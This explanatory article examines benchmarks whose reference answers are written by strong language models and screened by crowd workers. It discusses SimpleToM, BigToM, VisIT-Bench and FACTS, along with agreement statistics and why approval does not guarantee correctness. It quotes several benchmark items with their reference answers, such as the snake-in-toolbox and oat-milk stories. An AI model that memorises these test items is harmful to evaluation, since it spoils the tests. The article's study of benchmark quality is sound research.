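# Benchmarks whose reference answers are written by a strong model and screened by crowd workers

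## What a reference answer is and why models now write them

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence models, made up of a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and to judge whether a change to a model has improved it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some ability. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches a stored one.

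That stored answer is the reference answer. It is meant to state the ground truth, meaning what is really correct, but it can be wrong. Suppose the stored answer to an addition problem is 41 and the true total is 42. A model gets the mark for answering 41 but not for answering 42, and the scoring rule can't detect the mistake. The stored 41 is a wrong reference, an incorrect answer that the benchmark's makers released as ground truth.

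People have traditionally written the reference answers. Some newer benchmarks take them from a strong language model and keep only those that a small group of crowd workers (people who do short paid tasks online) score above a set threshold. This saves time and money, but whether an answer that passes should count as ground truth depends on what the workers checked and how often they miss an error.

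### Two ways to score against a reference

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines grading as deciding whether a model's response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. When that set has only one member, such as a date, a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option, a program can grade the response by comparing characters. This method, called exact matching, suits closed questions. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used it for at least part of the scoring.

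Exact matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but it is rigid. A program may treat "2.00" and "2$" as different answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared rule-based scoring with a language model's verdicts across 36 models and 15 tasks. The language model agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tasks, rule-based scoring lowered Qwen-3 32B's rank by about 18 places, mostly because the rules failed to match correct answers.

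Open questions are even harder to score, because a correct answer to "Why did she hide the letter?" can be worded in too many ways to list. Benchmarks usually score them with an LLM judge, a second language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the tested model's response, and checks whether the response matches the reference. Some LLM judges work without a reference. Bean and colleagues found LLM judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed, but their review only covers papers up to 2024 and the share has probably grown since.

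A model judge tends to grade more accurately when it can see a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify. They measured how closely different graders agreed with the true grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of machine writing, found that on one task an LLM judge agreed with human preferences in 92% of comparisons with a reference and 56% without one.

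These figures show how well a judge applies a correct reference, but a judge that follows the reference closely will also follow its errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments for outside evaluators, advises validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. That check will catch a faulty judge, but it will catch a wrong reference only if the human graders work out the answer themselves instead of taking it from the reference.

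### What it costs to have people write

Researchers wrote at least some of the items by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Doing this carefully takes time and money. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand research papers on AI, needed ten people to write questions and answers and ten more to check them. The writers earned a base rate of 30 yuan per question and had to revise a question if any of three language models answered it correctly. The work cost about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) in total. For *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark on finding relevant text and images, annotating one question took ten minutes on average and validating it took four. Even these annotators started from an answer and an AI-written explanation, which the interface showed them.

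Crowd workers cost less than specialists, but Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) argued in *WANLI* that workers who must write many examples soon fall back on a few habits, and that models then learn those habits instead of the task. One of their tests used MultiNLI, a crowd-written dataset in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A simple classifier trained on only the second sentence still chose the right label 49.6% of the time, where guessing would give 33%.

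### The method in outline

In the newer method, researchers prompt a strong model, the generator, to write candidate answers, and often the questions as well. Annotators, typically crowd workers who have passed a qualification test, then score each candidate, either with a yes or no or on a scale. The researchers keep the candidates that meet a threshold, such as a majority vote, a unanimous vote or a minimum mean score, and release them as reference answers. SimpleToM, a set of short stories about what characters know and do, was made in broadly this way.

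In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a larger case from Google, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had the model Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and write provisional answers to factual questions. Three independent annotators then checked each answer against online sources and had to find a Wikipedia page that supported it. If a simple correction could fix an item, an annotator supplied one and another annotator made the final decision. A companion set of search questions had some answers written by humans and others generated by machine. The researchers kept only the questions whose answers all three annotators marked as correct, the only right answer, and unlikely to change within five years. An LLM judge compares each tested model's response with the reference answer.

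Some benchmarks, such as *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), have LLM-written reference answers and no human-verified ground truth. One defence in the paper is that the benchmark measures relative performance, so systematic errors in the references affect all models equally and don't change the ranking. This holds only if all the tested models are equally likely to repeat the generator's mistakes, because a model that repeats a mistake scores higher than one that avoids it.

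### Where the idea came from

The arrangement developed with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to build a much larger version of ATOMIC, a human-written collection of everyday cause-and-effect knowledge. A typical entry links an event (someone starts running) to a likely result (they get in shape). GPT-3 produced about 6.5 million entries for an estimated $6,000. The comparable part of ATOMIC had about 600,000 entries and cost an estimated $40,000.

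Three annotators rated samples from both collections, and a majority accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's entries and 86.8% of the human-written ones. In one of GPT-3's bad entries, a man cannot find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing a shirt. To filter out such entries, West and colleagues collected accept-or-reject judgements on 10,000 of GPT-3's entries and trained a smaller model, which they called a critic, to predict them. Discarding the fifth of the collection that the critic rated lowest raised the acceptance rate to 88.4%. Keeping only the highest-rated 38% raised it to 96.4%, well above the rate for the human-written collection. However, the acceptance rate is based on the same kind of judgement that the critic had learned to predict. This matters little for common sense, since what most people accept is close to what the collection is supposed to contain, but it matters much more for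 questions of fact.

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, applied the idea of a trained filter to explanations. They gave GPT-3 questions with their correct answers and had it explain why each answer was right. Three crowd workers then marked each explanation as acceptable or not. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, all three workers accepted GPT-3's first explanation for 46.3% of questions. The researchers then drew four more explanations per question. Only 25.1% of these won unanimous approval, but 79.5% of questions had at least one explanation among the five that all three workers accepted. Overgenerating can therefore work even when a model is often wrong, as long as a later step picks out its better attempts. A filter trained on the workers' judgements selected a unanimously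 accepted explanation for 59.9% of test questions, against 52.0% for a rule based on GPT-3's own probabilities.

Wiegreffe and colleagues told those workers to treat the supplied answer as correct even if they disagreed with it, because people in pilot studies had marked down explanations for answers they thought wrong. That was a sensible control for a study of explanations, but it means the experiment did not test whether crowd workers can spot a wrong answer, which they must do when screening a benchmark.

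WANLI gave the workers a larger role. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 imitate groups of difficult examples from MultiNLI, filtered the output automatically, and sent 118,724 of the results to crowd workers. Two workers reviewed each example, which they could revise or discard, and supplied the label. The final dataset held 107,885 examples, 3.54% of which had been revised. MultiNLI is four times larger, but a model trained on WANLI did better than one trained on MultiNLI on all eight outside tests, with a lead of 11 percentage points on one of them.

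When the two workers chose different labels, the researchers picked one at random. Two of the researchers relabelled 80 of these disputed examples and agreed with each other only 49% of the time, which suggested real ambiguity more than carelessness. They kept such examples because a model can still learn something from one of several reasonable labels. That is a fair argument for training data but not for a test, where defensible answers will be marked wrong if they don't match the randomly picked label. WANLI's 5,000 test examples were drawn from the same pool as its training data.

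### Why judge instead of write

Wiegreffe and colleagues gave three reasons for having crowd workers judge text instead of writing it. Judging is faster and cheaper, researchers can combine several judgements into a more reliable label, and they can use agreement statistics to identify workers whose judgements are noisy.

Having workers judge answers instead of writing them saves money, but how much depends on what they have to judge. In one study, a worker took 35 to 39 seconds to judge five explanations and was paid $0.20. Liu and colleagues paid $0.12 per example reviewed. At that rate, two reviews of each example come to about $28,500, far more than the $677.89 they spent on GPT-3's output. For *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test made of questions with several right options, five people judged whether each question was clearly written, at $0.012 per judgement. Three experienced annotators, paid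 at least $35 an hour, checked whether the answers were correct. Judging is plausibly easier than writing for explanations, but this is much less certain for facts.

The other two reasons rest on inter-annotator agreement, which is how far annotators give the same judgements about the same items. Its simplest form is a percentage, and percentages can flatter. Take two workers who each judge the same 100 candidate answers:

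| | Worker B accepts | Worker B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A accepts | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Worker A rejects | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two workers agree on 88 of the 100 answers, but each accepts 90% of the answers. Two people who each accepted 90% at random would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance: (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is low here because the workers mostly disagree about which answers to reject, which matters for a filter. At least one worker rejects 16 of the answers, and both reject only four of those.

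West and colleagues reported 90.5% raw agreement among their annotators but a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two people) of only 0.41. A related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, can also handle missing judgements and rating scales. It ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 for the acceptability judgements of Wiegreffe and colleagues. Papers also define agreement differently. *MotiveBench* (2025) had five annotators answer each question and reported 98.17% consistency, counting a question as consistent if at least three of them agreed.

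Wiegreffe and colleagues used alpha to check workers during annotation. If a worker finished implausibly fast, or if dropping that worker's judgements raised alpha substantially, they removed the judgements and had the items annotated again. This rule catches people who click at random, but it would also catch a careful worker who kept rejecting wrong answers that everyone else accepted, because agreement statistics don't measure whether judgements are correct.

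## The steps from generated answer to benchmark item

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), the set of short stories mentioned earlier, followed this method from start to finish. It is meant to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe and to use this to predict and judge what they do.

In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. A tested model must answer three questions. Is the neighbour likely to know about the snake? Will the neighbour offer to help carry the toolbox, or stay away and alert animal control? If the neighbour offers to help, is that reasonable? According to the reference answers, the neighbour doesn't know, will offer to help, and is being reasonable. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got the second question wrong. It reasoned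 that the neighbour would put safety first, as though the neighbour knew about the snake.

### Writing the stories

Gu and colleagues began with ten everyday situations in which one person naturally lacks a fact that the reader has. Examples are a hidden flaw in second-hand goods, spoiled food in sealed packaging and the contents of someone else's locked phone. They wrote one example story for each situation by hand. A language model then suggested ten sets of characters and objects to suit each situation, such as a neighbour and a heavy-duty toolbox. For each set, a model wrote three stories, in which the hidden fact ranged from a minor problem to a serious danger. For each story, it also wrote one action the character would take next without knowing the fact and one the character would take after learning it.

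In the prompt for this step, the generator was told that the character did not know the hidden fact and was asked for the correct answer on that basis. A model taking the test has to infer that ignorance from two sentences, which explains how it can fail to find a reference answer it wrote itself. GPT-4o, one of the four generators, chose the right action for only 49.5% of the finished stories, about the rate expected by chance.

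In the first round, GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus wrote 1,200 stories, and crowd workers screened them. The researchers picked new example stories from the ones that scored best, and two newer models, GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet, wrote another 2,400 in a second round. The better examples made little difference to the workers' verdicts, and between 29% and 33% of each model's stories passed screening.

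The 3,600 stories came from only 400 sets of characters and objects. The prompt also required the same question and the same correct action in all three severity versions of a story, so one badly chosen action could spoil three items. Gu and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals as if the surviving stories were independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

### Screening the stories

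Gu and colleagues hired their annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, and paid them about $15 an hour. Applicants had to be in the United States, hold Amazon's "Masters" rating, and have at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. They then took a qualification test on five stories, some sound and some flawed. Five of the researchers had annotated the same stories separately and agreed on a key of acceptable answers. Of the 100 workers who took the test, 19 gave acceptable answers for all five stories.

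Three workers judged each of the 3,600 stories and its two actions. They answered four questions:

1. Is the hidden fact different from what people would normally expect?
2. Is the character unlikely to notice it?
3. Would the character take the first action only if unaware of the fact?
4. Would the character take the second action only if aware of it?

One "no" from any of the three workers removed a story. This left 1,147 stories, or 31.9% of the original set. Some of the removed stories may have been good, since each story needed twelve answers without a "no", and a single strict or careless worker could remove it.

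Gu and colleagues write that all three workers judged every aspect of the surviving stories to be valid, but the first two questions had a middle option, "possibly", which counted as a pass. A story could therefore enter the benchmark even if all three workers thought the character was only somewhat unlikely to notice the hidden fact. This does little harm to the question about awareness, which asks whether the character is *likely* to know, because "no" is still correct if knowing is somewhat unlikely. It is a bigger problem for the question about reasonableness, because a person who could have noticed a danger and didn't may have been careless.

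Workers also read on the form that the character "is NOT aware of" the hidden fact before judging whether the character would notice it. A worker who thought the neighbour would spot the snake had to contradict the form.

### Which reference answers the workers checked

The workers judged the story and the two actions. They saw only one of the three questions that the tested models would later answer, the one about what the character will do next. Gu and colleagues derived the reference answers from the workers' judgements, and some answers follow from those judgements more closely than others.

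| Question for the tested model | Reference answer | What the workers judged |
|---|---|---|
| Is the neighbour likely to know about the snake? | No | Whether the fact is unusual and hard to notice |
| What will the neighbour do? | Offer to help | Whether the neighbour would help only if unaware, and alert animal control only if aware |
| The neighbour offers to help. Is that reasonable? | Reasonable | Nothing directly |

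The first two reference answers are well supported. If the neighbour would offer help only when unaware, and would alert animal control only when aware, then an unaware neighbour will offer help. The third also depends on the assumption that people act reasonably when they do the normal thing without knowing about a hidden fact. That assumption is sound in the snake example, since nobody expects a neighbour to ask whether a toolbox is dangerous.

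It holds up less well in other stories. In one, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, hidden under his clothes, and a coworker invites him to a beach volleyball tournament. In the question, the coworker expects William to accept enthusiastically and doesn't suggest that he see a doctor, and the reference answer is "reasonable". Claude-3.5-Sonnet answered that expecting enthusiasm without allowing for reasons to decline is unreasonable whether or not the coworker knows about the bite. Gu and colleagues count this as a failure of theory of mind. Most people would probably agree that the coworker's expectation is reasonable, but a model could correctly identify what the coworker knows and still give the same answer as Claude. In another story, an athlete buys a recovery cream that a therapist has praised, without knowing that it contains a banned substance. An athlete who has to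 take drug tests might reasonably be expected to check the ingredients first.

Gu and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the low scores reflect the models' errors rather than faulty reference answers. They reworded the judgement question in various ways, for example by replacing "not reasonable" with "irresponsible", and three leading models still never scored above 30%, so the wording probably doesn't explain the low scores. This test can't detect faulty reference answers, though, because every version of the question used the same ones.

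They also gave models hints. One prompt reminded the model of its own answer about the character's awareness and told it to think carefully about what each person knew. Accuracy on the judgement question rose from 10.0% to 90.7% for Llama-3.1-405B, from 15.3% to 94.7% for GPT-4o and from 24.9% to 96.5% for Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Gu and colleagues treat these scores as a check on the quality of the data. The scores show that the reference answers follow consistently from what the characters know. But the hint directs the model to the same consideration the researchers used to set the answers, so a high score can't show that people would answer the question the same way.

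The human baseline is the only direct test of the reference answers. Gu and colleagues took five stories from each of the ten situations and collected one crowd worker's answer to each of the 150 questions. They report that people stayed accurate on all three types of question, and that their accuracy dropped much less than the models' on behaviour and judgement. This is good evidence that people agree with the typical judgement reference, but it covers only 50 of the 1,147 judgement questions. If people agreed with the reference on 45 of those 50, the true rate of agreement could easily be 8 percentage points above or below 90%. With only one answer per question, it is also impossible to tell whether a disagreement comes from a wrong reference or a worker's mistake.

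Every character in SimpleToM lacks the hidden fact, so the correct answer about awareness is always "no" and the correct judgement is always "reasonable". A program that always gave those two answers would score 100% on both types of question without reading the stories. Gu and colleagues left out stories with well-informed characters because a model can answer questions about them correctly just by describing the world as it is. That is a good reason not to count such stories as evidence of theory of mind, but they would have been useful as controls to detect a model that favours one answer.

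### Model scores and their dates

Gu and colleagues tested 21 models. The newest was GPT-5, dated August 2025, so the results don't cover the models of late 2026. GPT-5 scored 98.5% on awareness, 64.4% on behaviour and 40.0% on judgement. DeepSeek-R1 had the best judgement score, at 65.8%. All four generators scored below 25% on judgement, where guessing would give 50%. Scores that far below chance mean the models usually answered "not reasonable". They may be ignoring what the character knows, as Gu and colleagues believe, or applying a stricter standard of reasonable conduct in some stories. The effect of the hints suggests that the first explanation is right in most cases.

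Researchers still rely on these reference answers. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, used all 3,441 SimpleToM questions to test three small open models. Two of the three also appear in the original results, and their average scores differ widely between the studies even though the reference answers are the same. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 41.7% in the original study to 69.4% in the new one, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 60.4% to 51.5%. Gu and colleagues asked each model to reply with the letter of its choice, whereas Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. This may explain much of the difference.

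Saxena and colleagues also used the reference answers to teach the model. In some experiments they showed it a solved question from a related story, and in others they briefly trained it on one before testing it. A wrong reference answer in such a study would teach the model an error when used as an example and distort its score when used for grading.

### Screening answers that depend on human descriptions

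SimpleToM's generators invented the whole story, so the text contained everything a worker needed to know. Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had a harder problem with *VisIT-Bench*, because it tests how well models follow instructions about images and its generator, GPT-4, worked only from text. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test therefore wrote an instruction for each image and a caption detailed enough for someone to follow the instruction without seeing the image. One photograph shows a jeep with life advice printed on its wheel cover, and the instruction is to write a country song title based on that advice. The caption quotes the advice in full, and GPT-4 used it to propose "Tan Lines & Ticket Stubs: A Love Story Unbound".

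Workers then checked GPT-4's answers, and Bitton and colleagues discarded every item whose answer a worker marked as incorrect. The worker also had to say whether the error came from the caption or from GPT-4. For instructions about a single image, workers accepted 91.5% of the answers and attributed errors to the caption in 3.6% of items and to GPT-4 in 3.8%. For instructions about several images, they accepted only 63.0% and attributed errors to GPT-4 in 30.0% of items. The finished benchmark has 592 items, and the screening removed many of the multi-image questions that GPT-4 could not answer correctly.

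When the researchers replaced the captions with automatic ones for 150 single-image items, the share of correct GPT-4 answers dropped from 91% to 31%. If a caption leaves out a relevant object, GPT-4 can also write a sensible answer that doesn't fit the picture, and only a worker who looks closely at the image will notice the error.

Some VisIT-Bench tasks, such as coming up with a song title, have no single correct answer, so acceptance often means only that an answer is suitable. A suitable answer works well for comparison with other responses, but it would be a poor key for marking them wrong. Bitton and colleagues therefore showed crowd workers a model's response next to the reference and asked which was better. The strongest of the first models they tested, LLaMA-Adapter-v2, beat the reference in 27.4% of comparisons.

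### Checking a sample and releasing everything

Many researchers check only part of what a model has written and use the result to judge the rest. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), is an influential example. They used language models to write and filter questions for 154 datasets about how models behave, such as whether a model expresses a particular political view. Crowd workers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels they checked. In most of these datasets, the label records which answer would reveal the behaviour, so a worker can confirm it by reading carefully, without outside knowledge.

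Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built on that work to make BigToM, another test of theory of mind. They had GPT-4 fill in a template with a slot for each part of a story. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. GPT-4 also wrote one sentence in which Noor sees the swap and another in which she doesn't. The researchers assembled test items by choosing which sentences to include, and that choice determined the correct answer. If Noor sees the swap, she believes the pitcher holds almond milk. They made 25 versions of each of 200 stories, for a total of 5,000 items.

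This design has the controls that SimpleToM lacks. To get credit for saying that Noor still thinks the milk is oat milk after an unseen swap, a model must also answer correctly when Noor has seen the swap. A model that always gives the same answer therefore gets no credit.

Two of the researchers rated 100 of the 200 templates, with all their versions. One judged that 92% of the stories followed the intended structure, and the other 96%. Their average ratings for whether the stories tested the intended skill were 4.33 and 4.35 out of 5. Participants in an online study rated 200 items and gave them higher marks than items from SocialIQa, a crowd-written dataset. The 5,000 released items include all 25 versions of all 200 templates, so none were removed because of these ratings. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the generated stories contain errors of common sense, which would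 be roughly 150 items. Gu and colleagues later pointed out a story in which a man using a projector to show a documentary fails to notice a power cut.

Having people answer BigToM's questions tested the reference answers better than having people rate them, because the test scores revealed a problem that the ratings had missed. In some versions, the reader sees what a character does and has to work out what the character believes. People chose the reference answer for only 82% of these questions when the character knew the truth, and for 72% when the character didn't. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had learned of the change. If they are right, some of these questions have no definite answer, although the benchmark marks one option as correct. The two researchers had rated every version highly, and the participants had rated only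 the easier kind, in which the story makes clear what the character saw.

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger collection, ValuePrism. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that bear on thousands of human-written situations, such as lying to spare a friend's feelings. Annotators checked a 10% sample and approved about 91% of the entries. If the rest are equally good, about one unchecked entry in eleven would fail the same check, and users cannot tell which.

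*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) lowered the risk of error before any human check by giving the generator information that the tested models would not have, such as an encyclopedia article that contains the answer or a program that can calculate it. The generator therefore didn't have to rely on memory. Human checks still found errors in about 5% of the items. PhD students checked the mathematics questions, since crowd workers can't easily tell whether a proof or a calculation is right.

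The sample checks for BigToM and AutoBencher produced an estimate of the error rate but left most of the errors in place. The filter for SimpleToM covered every item and must have removed many bad stories, but it produced only a retention rate of 32%. Users need to know how many of the remaining reference answers are wrong, and they can't tell that from the retention rate. To find out, researchers would have to give a sample of the remaining questions to new people who haven't seen the reference answers. SimpleToM's human baseline is a small study of this kind.

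### Correcting answers and screening questions

Filters of this sort discard wrong answers, usually along with their questions. This suits a benchmark whose generator is right most of the time, but it would remove the questions needed in a benchmark meant to expose the generator's weaknesses. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents such a benchmark, built with a method called Self-Challenge. GPT-4 described patterns in the questions it got wrong, then wrote new questions that fit those patterns. It answered only about 45% of the resulting 1,835 questions correctly, so an accept-or-reject filter would have removed more than half of them and kept the ones GPT-4 could already answer.

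Chen and colleagues therefore had annotators correct GPT-4's answers, much as Cheng and colleagues did for simple errors in the FACTS benchmark. Correction keeps the difficult questions in the benchmark, but it brings back much of the labour the method was meant to save. It also requires annotators to know the right answer, whereas rejecting an answer only requires them to see that something is wrong with it.

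SATA-BENCH used five people to judge the clarity of each question and more experienced annotators to check the answers. It kept a question only if agreement that the question was clear exceeded 0.8. If agreement means the share of annotators who found the question clear, all five had to find it clear, since four out of five is exactly 0.8. The high cut-off is evidence that people understood the questions, but support for the reference answers comes only from the separate check.

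The table compares these designs. The last column lists what could still be wrong with an item after it has passed.

| Design | Who writes the answers | Who checks, and how much | Rule | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM, Gu and colleagues | Four language models write stories and actions | Three selected crowd workers check every story | One "no" removes the story, and "possibly" passes | Whether the action is reasonable, apart from 50 stories in the human baseline |
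| VisIT-Bench, Bitton and colleagues | GPT-4, from captions written by people | Selected crowd workers check every answer | An answer marked incorrect removes the item | Whether other answers would be equally good |
| BigToM, Gandhi and colleagues | GPT-4 fills in a template that fixes the answer | Two researchers rate half of the templates, and participants rate 200 items | Ratings only | Half of the templates, and whether the harder questions have a definite answer |
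| Model-written evaluations, Perez and colleagues | Language models write and filter the questions | Crowd workers rate examples | Agreement with the labels | Individual labels that no worker saw |
| ValuePrism, Sorensen and colleagues | GPT-4, for situations written by people | Annotators check a 10% sample | Approval rate only | The other 90% of entries |
| AutoBencher, Li and colleagues | A language model with extra information | Human checkers, with PhD students for mathematics | Estimated error rate | Which of the remaining items are wrong |
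| Self-Challenge, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 drafts the answers | Annotators correct them | Correction instead of removal | Mistakes that the annotators overlook or introduce |
| SATA-BENCH | Not part of the crowd screening | Five annotators judge the questions, and three others check the answers | Agreement above 0.8 that the question is clear | After the first step, whether the answer is correct |

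## Whether a passing answer is correct, acceptable or only agreed on

All the screening designs described so far rely on people approving an answer. An approved answer may be correct, acceptable (one of several answers a competent judge would allow), or only agreed on (shared by most of the annotators, rightly or wrongly). A benchmark that stores one reference answer and marks everything else wrong needs that answer to be correct and to have no acceptable alternatives. A high score from annotators doesn't guarantee either.

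### Four kinds of question

A sum has one correct total. If the total is 42 and three workers approve 41, their agreement has no bearing on the arithmetic.

The answer to a specialist medical question doesn't depend on lay opinion. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. A doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Both answers sound sensible to someone without medical training. Some medical questions also have several acceptable answers, since more than one treatment can be sound.

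Predictions about everyday life are harder to classify as correct, acceptable or only agreed on. A dropped glass will probably break, but it might bounce off a rubber mat. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arguments that Alter Minds* that the correct answer to such a question should be the one people agree is most plausible. For an earlier paper, *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), the same group collected 5,000 plausibility ratings for answers to 250 questions from two commonsense benchmarks. For more than 20% of the questions, the answer that people rated highest was not the reference answer.

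In a moral dilemma, such as whether to lie to spare a friend's feelings, two thoughtful people can weigh honesty and the friend's well-being differently.

| Question | Can everyone agree and be wrong? | Can two different answers both be right? |
|---|---|---|
| The total of a column of figures | Yes | No |
| A specialist medical question | Yes | Sometimes |
| What a person will do next | Yes, if people misjudge how others behave | Yes, though one may be more likely |
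| Whether to lie to spare a friend | Philosophers disagree | Philosophers disagree |

### The argument for trusting the workers' scores

The case for treating screened answers as ground truth has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can recognise a correct answer that they could not have written.
2. The annotators have the knowledge, or the sources, that this takes.
3. Their scores report whether an answer is correct, and not how fluent it is.
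4. So answers with high scores are correct.

### Recognising an answer one could not write

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes many attempts, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying 89 by 97. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains more generally that writing an answer involves searching through a vast number of possibilities, while judging one does not. Nobody has proved whether such a search can always be avoided, which is the P versus NP problem. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction between remembering a name and picking it out of a list, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes.

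*Hard2Verify* (2025) found a comparable gap in language models. Three models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and then judged their own steps. Each model judged steps correctly more often than it wrote correct steps. A model that approved every step would be right exactly as often as its steps were correct, so the result shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything.

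The advantage of judging an answer over producing one also shrinks when a question has many correct answers. Chandak and colleagues consider someone who guesses at random and checks each guess. The expected number of guesses is the number of possible answers divided by the number of correct ones, so if one answer in ten is correct, it takes about ten guesses. Almost anyone can think of one sensible reason why a girl might hide a letter, but it can be harder to decide whether somebody else's far-fetched reason is acceptable.

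*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) lists the kinds of false claim that are easy to catch: those that break the rules of syntax, arithmetic or a formal specification, and those that contradict a cited source or a well-indexed fact. Such checks cover sums and many factual questions, but not moral dilemmas or most predictions. *Rubric Curriculum RL* concludes that where no exact check exists, picking the answers a judge prefers raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any of them is correct.

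To confirm that an answer is the only correct one, a worker may have to search for others. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had a model turn solvable competition problems into unanswerable ones, to test whether other models would admit that they didn't know. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The altered version omits the fact that the numbers start at 1. One model answered that the erased number was 37, which passes a check because the numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 have exactly that average. The numbers from 18 to 52 without 21 also have that average, but a worker who checked only the proposed answer would approve it without discovering this.

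*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this blind spot in language models that reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models noticed a planted wrong entry six to seven times as often as a missing right one. After a correction for false alarms, the detection rates were 30% and 9%. A reviewer can read a wrong entry and question it, but has to think of a missing one unprompted. People face the same difficulty, which makes it hard to confirm that a question has no other acceptable answer. The FACTS annotators had to confirm this for the benchmark's search questions.

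### Having the knowledge it takes

Lay workers can match experts when the evidence is in front of them. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked crowd workers and medical experts which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms, for example that a drug treats a disease. The crowd was right 81% of the time and the experts 79%. The experts sometimes marked a relation that they knew to be true but that the sentence didn't state. For example, one sentence mentioned the physician who first linked haemophilia with a joint disease. Experts marked that haemophilia causes the joint disease, while the crowd marked no relation.

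The workers didn't need to know any medicine, because they were asked what the sentence said. SimpleToM's workers didn't need specialist knowledge either, and the FACTS annotators could look things up online.

This premise often fails for harder material. Many of the problems that Shi and colleagues altered came from mathematical olympiads and similar contests, and they judged that crowd workers could not reliably check the results. AutoBencher's developers gave their mathematics questions to PhD students for the same reason. Two members of Shi's team reviewed random samples themselves and found that 86.93% of the problems altered by OpenAI's o3-mini were properly unanswerable, compared with 66.78% of those altered by GPT-4o.

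The two reviewers' kappa was only 0.519. If each accepted about 77% of the problems, midway between the two models' rates, they would have agreed on about 83% and disagreed on about one in six, even though both had relevant expertise. Shi and colleagues give an informed judgement about crowd workers, but they did not test them or measure their error rate.

Shekar and colleagues measured how lay people judge answers in a field they don't know. Four physicians classed 56% of GPT-3's answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. Ninety-six participants then said whether individual answers were valid. They approved 95% of the highly accurate answers, 87% of the less accurate ones and 81% of answers written by doctors. If one such participant screened all 150 of GPT-3's answers, the share of highly accurate answers would rise only from 56% to 58% among the approved answers.

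Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. An answer counted as less accurate if most of the physicians marked it "maybe", and the physicians knew that a model had written it. In a further experiment, physicians who didn't know the source rated GPT-3's answers about as highly as the doctors', while those who knew rated GPT-3's answers lower. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, not checking facts for a benchmark. Even so, the participants showed little ability to tell the answers that physicians trusted from those that physicians doubted.

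Training can matter even for tasks that look like common sense. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers' and experts' ratings of empathy. The median kappa was 0.33, and the crowd gave higher average scores on 18 of 21 measures. The crowd workers had not studied the theories the experts applied. It is less clear that the experts were right, because people who receive comforting messages are usually not experts either.

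### Scoring correctness and not fluency

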